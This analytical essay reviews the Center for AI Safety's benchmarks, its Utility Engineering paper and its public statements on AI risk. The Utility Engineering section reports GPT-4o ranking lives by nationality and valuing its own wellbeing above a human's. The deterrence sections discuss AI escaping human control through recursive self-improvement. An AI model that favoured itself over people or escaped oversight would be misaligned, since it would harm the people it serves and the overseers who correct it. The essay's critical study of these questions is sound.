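CAIS and Scale AI asked experts around the world to submit questions for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, half a million dollars in all, and anyone whose question they accepted could be a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people contributed. About 41% of the questions are mathematics. Others ask about closed syllables in Biblical Hebrew, or how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. The rules banned anything related to weapons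 of mass destruction, so HLE has none of WMDP's subject matter.

Each question had to pass through a filter:

1. The contributor submitted it to several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.
2. If the question needed a typed answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple choice, one model could get it right, in case of a lucky guess.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees suggested improvements, and then the organizers and expert reviewers chose which questions to keep.

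Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models would get wrong, and about 13,000 succeeded. Reviewers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates. The organizers published 2,500 and kept others private to check later whether a developer had trained a model on the public ones.

This procedure guaranteed low scores at first. GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%, after the organizers had removed almost every question those four models could answer. They scored above zero mainly because models don't always give the same answer twice and can guess on multiple-choice questions. Scale AI announced that models had answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, which was true but partly a result of the filtering. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) concede in their longer account in *Nature* that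 the low scores are "partially by design".

"Partially" seems fair. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that the organizers had not used to filter questions, got only 8.5% on the questions without images. The exam was hard for the models of the time in general, not just for the four used as filters.

The organizers also asked each model how confident it was in its answers. The models were usually confident, even though most of their answers were wrong. The calibration error, which is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 89% for GPT-4o and still 50% for GPT-5. The filter inflates these figures too, because a test made of questions that models get wrong will contain many that they get wrong with confidence. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot misleads users on ordinary questions.

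### From 8% to 74%

Scores stayed low for a few months and then climbed quickly. The first four rows below come from the *Nature* paper. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from a web page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* that summarizes Anthropic's tests. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, measured Claude Fable 5. The last score is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

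| Model | Released | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 8.0% | Used to filter the questions |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 8.5% | Questions without images |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 21.6% | All questions |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.3% | All questions |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8% | No tools |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 64.7% | With web search and other tools |
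| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 55.5% | Questions without images |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 74.2% | With tools |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Tools added about eight points to Mythos Preview's score, so part of the rise from 8% to 74.2% comes from letting models look things up and run code. Without tools, the record still rose from 8.0% to 56.8% in about sixteen months.

The filter may account for a few points of the rise in scores, but not for sixty. A critic could argue that it creates alarm later, because it lowers the first scores and makes the rise look steeper than the real improvement. If that were the main explanation, a new model of about the same ability should have scored much higher when first tested, since nobody had selected the questions against it. DeepSeek R1 didn't, and neither did Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 7.8% in 2025.

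Memorization is harder to rule out, since HLE's questions are public. When Anthropic ran the test with tools, it blocked websites known to discuss HLE, used a second model to check the transcripts for answers that seemed to come from such sites, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. These steps address answers looked up during the test, but not answers the model was trained on. The private questions are meant to address those.

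For its first year, people mostly found HLE reassuring. A University of Sydney commentary (2026) described the exam as a probe of what AI systems "cannot do". Texas A&M University (2026) quoted HLE contributor Tung Nguyen as saying in February that the gap between AI and human intelligence "remains wide". *Nature* had received the paper the previous May and published it in late January, with GPT-5's 25.3% as the highest score. Mythos Preview more than doubled that score in April, so by then the published account of HLE made AI look weaker than it was.

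HLE's usefulness to supporters of regulation therefore depends on the year. In early 2025 opponents of new laws could point out that the best models failed more than nine questions in ten, but supporters can now point to the rise in scores since then. The organizers wrote that HLE would give policymakers a "common reference point" for discussing risks and governance, but also that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. HLE contains no test of harm. It also came out too late to help the Action Fund with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed four months earlier.

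### The wrong answers

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, reported that many of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were wrong. It had been testing its own tools on these questions and found some of the official answers baffling. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each lasting about a thousandth of a second, and theorists expect it would be a solid.

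FutureHouse used an AI tool to search the scientific literature for evidence on each answer and the reasoning supplied with it, and had human experts review a sample of 150 questions. Published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers and supported about 51%. The rest depended on how one read the question. FutureHouse's margin of error of 3.7 percentage points looks too narrow, because that is one standard error for a sample of 150, and the usual 95% margin would be about twice as wide. Even at the bottom of that wider range, more than a fifth of the answers would be wrong.

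The prize rules help explain why there are so many errors. Contributors earned money for questions that models got wrong, and a model's answer counted as wrong whenever it differed from the contributor's. A question with a mistaken answer was therefore likely to pass the filter. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts, or 3,500, had mistaken answers and that models never happened to agree with them. All 3,500 would pass and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that went on to human review. The true proportions are unknown, but a filter like this can turn a small error rate into a large one.

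Human review was supposed to catch the mistakes. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The organizers confirm that they did not expect reviewers to verify every solution.

The organizers had checked the questions before they released HLE. They hired students from leading American universities to solve samples of 200 questions, and passed disputed answers between the students, the contributors and themselves until everyone agreed. After removing or revising the types of question that caused trouble, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. After FutureHouse's audit, they added the results of a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed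 with 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question, a rule they said was close to FutureHouse's method.

The *Nature* paper also gives reasons why an outside reviewer might wrongly reject an answer. Some answers depend on a decades-old paper that only one reviewer knew about. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, and a reviewer may not find independent proof of it. Other answers rest on contributors' own laboratory experience.

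The first two are good reasons to use several reviewers. The third is awkward for anyone who defends CAIS by saying that outsiders can check its work. If an answer depends on something a contributor saw in the laboratory and never published, outsiders have to take it on trust, even if the dataset is open. The organizers deliberately chose such questions to test knowledge that isn't on the internet, which made HLE harder to audit as well as harder to pass.

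Both sides' figures show a serious problem in HLE's chemistry and biology questions, but those make up only about 18% of the exam. If FutureHouse's 29% applied to all of them, the errors would affect about 5% of HLE. Errors matter more as scores rise. If 15.4% of the answers were wrong, a model could score above about 85% only by matching some of the wrong answers. This hardly mattered when o1 scored 8%, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, so most of the questions it missed could be faulty.

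A wrong official answer makes AI look worse, because a model loses a mark for being right, while WMDP's shortcuts made it look better. It is hard to see a political motive behind both kinds of error, and the way people wrote and selected the questions can explain both. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to stump the models, and its argument did not involve CAIS's lobbying. FutureHouse had an interest of its own, since its tools search published papers and lose marks when the official answer contradicts those papers. But it was hardly an opponent of CAIS, as its main backer, Eric Schmidt, had written *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks earlier that year.

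FutureHouse published a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that it had vetted. The organizers announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they would keep correcting and adding to. CAIS and Scale AI later produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions divided equally between reasoning and knowledge. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 68%, and did much better on reasoning (78%) than on knowledge (58%). According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the models had no tools, so they could not look up answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%, the highest for a model from a developer that releases its models' weights.

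HLE-Diamond is a better exam, but its questions aren't private either, so memorization remains a worry. Its scores also aren't directly comparable with earlier HLE scores, since a model could do better because CAIS removed bad questions, or worse because it removed easy ones.

### The name

The wrong answers in the answer key are a separate issue from whether "Humanity's Last Exam" was a good name. The name would be just as grand if every answer were correct.

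The working title of Humanity's Last Exam was something like "The Last Stand", which the organizers dropped as too apocalyptic, according to *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, a wiki-style article on systems-analysis.ru. The name they chose has the modest meaning that this might be the last exam of its type anyone needs to write, because models that pass it will be too capable to be tested by questions with short, known answers. Phan and colleagues called it the "final" benchmark of that kind. Most people who see the name in a headline won't know this, and coming from an organization famous for a statement about extinction, the name suggests the end of humanity.

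When the work appeared in *Nature*, its title had changed to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The description no longer included the word "final", and the paper gave the test's full name once, then used HLE throughout. Nothing in the method depended on the old title, which suggests that much of the drama was publicity. Legislators who heard about HLE in 2025 therefore got a more dramatic impression than readers of the journal a year later.

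### Hiring AI as a freelancer

An exam can't show an employer whether AI can do a job. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this with 240 real projects, most of which came from freelancers on the freelance website Upwork. The projects included architectural plans, animated videos, simple games and data dashboards. The freelancers supplied the client's instructions, any accompanying files and the work they had delivered. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest had taken more than 100 hours. Together, the projects had taken over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000.

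The researchers gave each AI agent the same instructions and files. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that passed. An agent got no credit for finishing most of a project, just as a client wouldn't pay for a video that stopped halfway through.

The best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupted files, missing parts of the job, or work that no professional would have sent to a client.

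The results pleased people who doubted that AI was about to replace workers, and CAIS was now providing evidence for those who thought its own field was prone to exaggeration. *WIRED* ran the story under the headline "AI Agents Are Terrible Freelance Workers". Hendrycks told the magazine he hoped the results would give people a more accurate idea of what AI could do.

The critics' theory does not predict this kind of result. CAIS could have chosen an easier test. One made mainly of software and writing, already AI's strongest subjects, would have produced much higher scores, and so would giving credit for partly finished work. Mazeika and colleagues instead picked a broad mix of projects and a strict standard, and both choices kept the rate low.

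There are reasons not to make too much of the 2.5% automation rate. It is compatible with CAIS's main beliefs, since someone can think that AI may cause human extinction in ten years and also that it makes poor animated videos in 2025. A low starting point leaves room for a dramatic rise later, as happened with HLE. Scale AI, whose staff co-wrote the paper, sells the human work that developers use to train their models, so it had a commercial reason to show that developers needed more of that work. None of these interests required a rate of 2.5%, though, and CAIS published the figure prominently.

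The projects leave out work that requires talking to a client or cooperating with a team, so even an agent that passed all 240 might not be able to replace a freelancer. The test could also understate the effect on jobs, because it provides little information about cases where one person with an AI tool does the work of three. An agent that finished 80% of every project would score zero but could still put people out of work.

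By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 3.75%, or nine projects. That is 50% more than Manus, but the difference is only three projects, too few to show a trend. The rates for 2025 models are also not a good guide to agents released a year later.

The first results weakened the argument for urgent laws on job losses. They did not support the case for a law like SB 1047, which concerned mass casualties and large-scale damage. People who responded to the results mostly discussed what agents could do, and do not seem to have mentioned CAIS's lobbying partner.

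### Putting a price on lives

*Utility Engineering* is harder to defend. It came out in February 2025, a few weeks after HLE, with Mantas Mazeika as lead author and Hendrycks as senior author. The researchers examined whether language models are "merely parroting opinions" or have coherent values that shape their decisions. They concluded that coherent values emerge as models become more capable, and that some of those values are disturbing.

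The researchers listed several hundred possible outcomes, from receiving a sum of money to events in world politics. They showed a model two of these at a time and made it say which it preferred. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because models sometimes favor whichever option comes first. If a model always chose whichever outcome came first, they treated the two as equally attractive.

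They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome has an average utility, μ, and some random variation, σ². The probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% if the averages are equal and approaches 100% if x's average is much higher. If a model has inconsistent preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, no choice of numbers will fit them well.

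Larger models fitted much better. They contradicted themselves less often, and their preferences about gambles more closely matched what their preferences about the individual outcomes implied. This is the study's most solid finding. It is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that had learned a consistent picture of what people online tend to approve of would produce the same pattern.

The finding that got the attention was about human lives. The researchers had GPT-4o choose between saving different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a curve to its choices for each country:

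utility of saving N people = a × ln(N) + b

From these curves they calculated how many people from one country the model would trade for one person from another. They reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It ranked people in Nigeria, Pakistan and India above people in Britain, Germany and the United States, and in another comparison it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

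The logarithm makes these exchange rates very sensitive. If two countries have the same value of a, the rate is e raised to the power of (difference in b) ÷ a. A difference of 2.3 times a gives a rate of ten to one, half that difference gives about three to one, and twice that difference gives a hundred to one. A modest change in how often the model picks one country over another can therefore produce a shocking change in the exchange rate between their lives.

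Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published the main technical criticism a month later in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They studied surveys meant to measure which culture's values a model shares, and found that the answers changed with trivial details of presentation, such as the layout of the options. They used the result about nationalities, which came from forcing GPT-4o to choose, as a case study. When they added a way to express no preference, GPT-4o mostly used it.

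This is a serious objection, because a person asked whether to save a stranger from Japan or a stranger from America would probably refuse to rank them. If a researcher insisted on an answer, the person would have to choose on some basis, perhaps a vague sense of which country is poorer. They would show a consistent preference if asked repeatedly, but it would be absurd to call that preference how they value human life.

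The defense is that the preferences weren't random. Mazeika and his co-authors translated and reworded their questions, put irrelevant text before them and relabeled the options, and the utilities stayed broadly the same. A tie-break also can't explain a rate of ten to one, which implies that GPT-4o would save one Japanese person over five Americans. And an AI agent with a real decision to make may not be able to decline to choose.

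These arguments show that GPT-4o had a real tendency when forced to choose, but not that the tendency is a value the model acts on. To test whether it is, researchers would have to give agents tasks in which nationality mattered but nobody asked about it, and see whether the agents treated people differently. Their behavior in such tasks would be much better evidence of discrimination than their answers to hypothetical questions.

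*Utility Engineering* describes its results as "emergent value systems" and warns that adjusting a model's outward behavior may not be enough to control it. The paper has good evidence that models make consistent choices, but its language goes well beyond that evidence. Of the works considered so far, this is the clearest case of CAIS leaning towards alarm, mainly in how it interpreted the results.

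The study's political use was probably not what the Action Fund would have chosen. In October 2025 a pseudonymous blogger called Arctotherium applied its method to newer models, testing race, sex, religion and immigration status as well as nationality. In most models' answers, white people's lives counted for less than those of other groups, and the answers from Elon Musk's Grok 4 Fast came closest to equal treatment. The results spread quickly among people who already thought that AI companies had built left-wing politics into their products, a concern President Trump had taken up that July when he ordered federal agencies to avoid "woke" AI.

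That is an argument for government pressure on AI developers, but pressure very different from SB 1047's safety plans and shutdown switches. The study also gives some support to people who want those measures, because outside testing looks more sensible if developers don't know what preferences their models have picked up. The researchers proposed retraining models to match the choices of a simulated assembly of citizens, and tried it on a small open model. But somebody still has to decide which citizens to simulate, which the experiment can't settle.

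Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell based their criticism on experiments, and it does not depend on CAIS's lobbying. Casper also co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, which exposed the shortcuts in WMDP. Two of the most damaging technical criticisms of CAIS's work thus involved the same AI safety researcher, who had no obvious wish to see the field fail.

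## Public statements on AI risk, from extinction in 2023 to Anthropic in 2026

Other researchers have rerun CAIS's tests, but readers can judge its public statements only by their wording, the people who signed them and any evidence behind them. CAIS published the first of its two best-known statements, a warning about extinction, in May 2023, two months before the Action Fund existed. It organized the second, an attack on Anthropic, in November 2026, when the fund had been lobbying for three years. Between the two, Hendrycks co-wrote a national security strategy that compared the race for advanced AI to the nuclear standoff.

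### One sentence about extinction

CAIS released the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence of 22 words, on May 30, 2023. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks on the same scale. They gave no probability or date, did not explain how AI might kill everyone, and proposed no law.

David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter because more people could agree to it. Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit worried about AI, had asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anyone who shared its concern about AI but opposed a pause had a reason not to sign.

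The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the page that now hosts the sentence, gives as a second reason that people can find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement should help. A young researcher who feared looking foolish could sign beneath the names of famous professors. CAIS originally called the text the Statement on AI Risk, so the current title is more alarming. The page now also has a link labeled "Take action" beside the list of signatories.

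The statement was so short that someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it, and so could someone who put it at one in two. Both might reasonably call the risk a global priority. The signatures therefore show that many experts took the danger seriously, but not how large they thought it was or what they wanted governments to do.

The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates, the philosophers Peter Singer and Daniel Dennett, and the musician Grimes also signed, as did Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation became CAIS's main donor.

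The signatories' names were the only evidence the statement offered. They were good evidence that serious people held this opinion, which CAIS needed to establish. A survey is better evidence of opinion because it covers a defined group of researchers and includes those who disagree. The 2024 survey of conference authors found that the worry was common among people who had not volunteered for a campaign.

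CAIS got governments' attention without using a lobbyist. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". When reporters asked the White House press secretary about it, she said the country had to reduce AI's risks in order to seize its opportunities.

### Publicity and regulatory capture

Critics quickly questioned the executives' motives. Some thought the warning was publicity, since saying a product could end humanity also advertises its power. Others suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules in their favor and keep out competitors. *The Atlantic* ran an article headlined "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy".

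Timnit Gebru objected that the warnings came from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and journalist, saw the influence of TESCREAL, critics' term for a group of futurist ideologies that includes effective altruism and transhumanism. Human Rights Watch wanted scientists to work on existing harms. Skeptics also pointed to failed predictions about AI, such as those about self-driving cars.

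Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, a matter of "yes/and" rather than "either/or". He listed bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and weapons among the urgent dangers. His reply is fair about what people ought to care about, but it doesn't answer the complaint that extinction was taking up most of the attention.

The best reply in 2023 to doubts about the signatories' motives was that most of the professors who signed had no AI product to sell, and that Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely. In October 2026 Alexander added that the companies' leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. He also wrote that a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

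Alexander makes a good case that the executives were sincere, but sincere people can still favor rules that suit their companies. A better defense against the charge of regulatory capture is that the statement proposed no rules. When the Action Fund did propose rules a year later, OpenAI and Google opposed them, which counts against the view that they signed in order to be regulated.

Critics directed most of this suspicion at the companies. They distrusted CAIS mainly because of its association with those companies, whether or not it had a lobbying arm.

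### A theory of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks published with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in March 2025, was a very different document. It had three authors instead of hundreds of signatories, and it offered a long argument instead of a sentence. Its subject is superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The central argument runs like this:

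1. If one country builds superintelligence and controls it, that country could dominate all the others. If it builds superintelligence and loses control, everyone is in danger. Its rivals lose either way.
2. A rival that sees such a project getting close therefore has a strong reason to stop it.
3. It probably can, because the project needs huge data centers, scarce chips and many employees. The rival could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, in the last resort, bomb the data centers.
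4. Each government knows that the others can do this, so none of them makes an all-out attempt to get superintelligence first.

The authors called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers won't attack each other because neither would survive. They thought it already described relations between the United States and China. To make it more stable, they suggested that governments agree on which kinds of sabotage count as more serious, build data centers away from cities and let each other see more of what they are doing.

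They also argued against a November 2024 recommendation by a congressional commission on China for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. By the logic of MAIM, China would try to stop it. The paper's other two parts covered keeping dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists, and strengthening the American economy and armed forces.

The paper's evidence was Cold War history and reasoning about incentives. Two of its authors had business interests in the subject. Wang's company worked for the military, and Schmidt was backing a maker of military drones. The paper recommended that the United States learn to produce such drones without relying on China. These interests don't make the deterrence argument wrong, and if anything, a defense contractor would have gained more from a Manhattan Project.

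### The objections to deterrence

Within two weeks, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). RAND is a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate after an obvious attack. MAIM requires a country to strike before any harm has happened, because of what a rival's computers might soon be able to do. That is closer to preventive war, and a government that guessed wrong could start one over an ordinary data center.

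Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, developed the point about guessing in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the magazine Hendrycks edits. He argued that spies might miss a real project or mistake a harmless one for a bid for dominance. Counting a rival's chips helps only if progress depends on chips, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just surprised American observers by doing so much with relatively few.

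David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a threat deters only if both sides know what will trigger it and there is still time to act when that happens. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, countries could have very little time to act after they notice, so they would have to set the trigger much earlier.

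Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of CAIS replied in AI Frontiers with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They emphasized one trigger, an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation builds the next. They argued that a project of that size would be hard to hide from a determined rival, and that deterrence did not need perfect information. They also thought the alternatives were worse.

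The reply is stronger on secrecy than on timing. Thousands of employees and a data center that uses as much power as a city are hard to hide. But companies hand research over to AI gradually, and nothing signals the point at which people are no longer needed. A rival might know all about the project and still not know whether it had reached that point.

These critics disputed the theory but did not address the authors' lobbying, although the Action Fund had spent the previous year campaigning for SB 1047. The fund does not seem to have built a campaign around the paper. Its priorities overlap with the paper's, for example on chip manufacturing, but many groups in Washington wanted the same things in 2025.

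### The MisAnthropic Statement

Twenty months later, CAIS's attack on Anthropic also centered on an intelligence recursion, under the more common name of recursive self-improvement. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long, went online on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good".

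The last phrase recalls the attack on utilitarians at AI companies that Hendrycks published in September. In a short preamble, the signatories say they picked Anthropic, though its rivals are in the same race, because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation to advance its ambitions.

CAIS gave two accounts of its role in the statement. Its press release for the launch, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), describes CAIS as joining "a rare coalition of prominent figures". Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in CAIS's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the statement "was led by CAIS". The newsletter's account is correct. The statement's website names no organizer, but both of its contact addresses are CAIS mailboxes, and Hendrycks's name comes last on the list.

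The press release wasn't strictly false, since an organizer can also sign, but it made the coalition look as though it had formed by itself and CAIS had joined later. That made the verb a poor choice for a campaign against misleading branding. The next day, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'*, published by The Next Web, that CAIS had organized the coalition.

### What the charges rest on

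CAIS backed the statement with three specific charges, which makes it easier to check than the 2023 sentence on extinction. It said that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, weakened its safety policy in February, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its president, Daniela Amodei, stressed its "safety-first" culture from the stage at the Nasdaq. American companies have to tell investors about serious risks before they sell shares, so the warning doesn't prove hypocrisy. Anthropic and its accusers disagree about whether anyone who believes the warning should be building the technology.

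Anthropic does not seem to have replied to the statement directly. A spokesperson gave Nolan the company's general answer, that it wants a "race to the top on safety". The idea is that if Anthropic shows a careful developer can also succeed commercially, its rivals will have to compete on safety too. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the rivals following and on Anthropic staying careful while it competes with them.

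Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed the statement and published a longer case the next day, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, under the name So8res (2026). He admitted that he had no "confident answer" about whether it is right to build a deadly technology because you would do it more safely than the competition. But he thought anyone who did so also had a duty to do everything possible to change the situation. He complained that when Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's leader, Dario Amodei, in a September interview whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to what Jacob Coxon had meant by resigning from the company. Soares thought Amodei was too evasive about the danger, while the statement takes the company's warnings as given and attacks it for building the technology anyway.

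The charge about safety pledges concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules on the precautions it must take as its models become more capable. Constantin reports that, by CAIS's account, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if other companies did not. This is the most concrete of the three charges, and the change matters because those commitments were the part of the policy that could have hurt Anthropic most.

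The word "quietly" is the weak part of the statement, since the February change made the news and CAIS wrote about it within weeks. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the reasoning that a developer who held back alone would fall behind the others and do little to reduce the overall risk. It called this a "vicious cycle", in which looser commitments speed up AI development and so encourage companies to loosen them further. The newsletter criticised the whole industry and gave a more sympathetic account of Anthropic's position than CAIS did in November.

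The word "quiet" fits some earlier changes better. An automatic summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a post claiming that Anthropic had removed several commitments over time without openly acknowledging it. These included a commitment to define the next level of precautions before training models at the current level, and one on protection against employees who might steal or leak a model. Whether these changes were quiet depends on how prominently a company should announce revisions to a long policy document.

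Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought even the original policy was inadequate. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic had always concentrated too much on distant catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She said the company was now dropping its "veneer of safety". She would probably criticise CAIS's priorities on similar grounds.

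The lobbying charge is harder to settle. In October 2026 someone gave the press a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is himself worried about extinction. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he judged the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law.

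Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices that wanted to see it, and left out some things Anthropic would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in a second piece, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that people in Congress treat a bill you circulate as what you are asking for. Amodei also responded to Nathan Calvin, who was the Action Fund's counsel during the SB 1047 campaign.

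A single federal law in place of many state laws would certainly suit Anthropic, but it would suit OpenAI and Google just as well, so calling it "self-serving" doesn't mean it would have given Anthropic an advantage over them. The history of SB 1047 also gives evidence for both sides, since Anthropic's criticism led to changes that CAIS could fairly say weakened the bill, but Anthropic then came to support it.

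### Old critics among the signatories

The site opened with about 90 names, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Sheldon Glashow, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 within a week. Anyone can add a name through a form and confirm it by email, so the later total is a weaker sign of expert agreement than the first list.

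Several people on the first list had once been critics of CAIS or of its cause, and others had worked with it:

| Signatory | Earlier connection |
|---|---|
| Émile P. Torres | Argued against the 2023 statement |
| Stephen Casper | Co-wrote critical studies of WMDP and *Utility Engineering* |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Co-wrote the critical study of *Utility Engineering* |
| Guillaume Verdon ("Beff Jezos") | Founded e/acc, a movement to build AI as fast as possible |
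| David Krueger | Proposed the one-sentence format in 2023 |
| John Sherman | Was CAIS's director of public engagement |

Casper and Hadfield-Menell evidently saw no contradiction between criticizing CAIS's experiments and signing its statement. They were right, because the faults in *Utility Engineering* don't weaken the charges against Anthropic, and the paper is no more convincing because they signed.

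Verdon and other accelerationists are more surprising signatories, because they want faster AI development, while the protest groups on the same list want to stop it. Hendrycks told reporters that coalition members "disagree on almost everything", and he presented this as a strength. Their disagreement makes it unlikely that a single ideology or donor is behind the statement, but the signatories could have had opposite complaints.

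For example, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) had reported four months earlier that Anthropic was the only leading AI company that declined to sign a letter, led by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Supporters of open models, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the programmer George Hotz, therefore had reason to see Anthropic as too eager for restrictions, while many of the safety advocates think it isn't restrained enough. Both groups could agree to the phrase "self-serving regulation" and still disagree about what good regulation would be.

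Like the 2023 statement, this one avoids the issue by not specifying a remedy. To "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power could mean refusing to buy its shares or work there, or supporting a law. Because CAIS mentioned no bill, the statement wasn't lobbying as tax law defines it either.

Some signatories also had commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor, and now runs another AI company. Hendrycks had been advising Anthropic's competitors until that same day. These interests matter less than they would have in 2023, when the signatories' names were the only evidence. Readers can now compare Anthropic's old and new policies without relying on the signatories' reputations.

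Hinton and Bengio, two of the best-known signatories from 2023, were not among the names on the site at the launch. They might have disagreed, disliked singling out one company, or not wanted to get involved.

Hendrycks has claimed that some groups agreed with the statement but feared losing funding if they signed. That is plausible, given Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic, but nearly impossible to check, because a group with that fear would be unlikely to say so publicly.

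### A divided safety movement

Many people who worry about AI had already turned against Anthropic. Steven Adler told Nolan that the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

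Others were less sure. Mowshowitz had written in October that Anthropic sometimes did admirable things against its own interests and sometimes did deeply disappointing ones. He thought a company could be the best available and still not be good enough. The phrase "not a safe AI company" is ambiguous on this point. If it means that nobody can yet promise to build superintelligence safely, it is probably true of every leading developer. But to show that Anthropic is more dangerous than the others, CAIS needed to compare them, and its statement does not.

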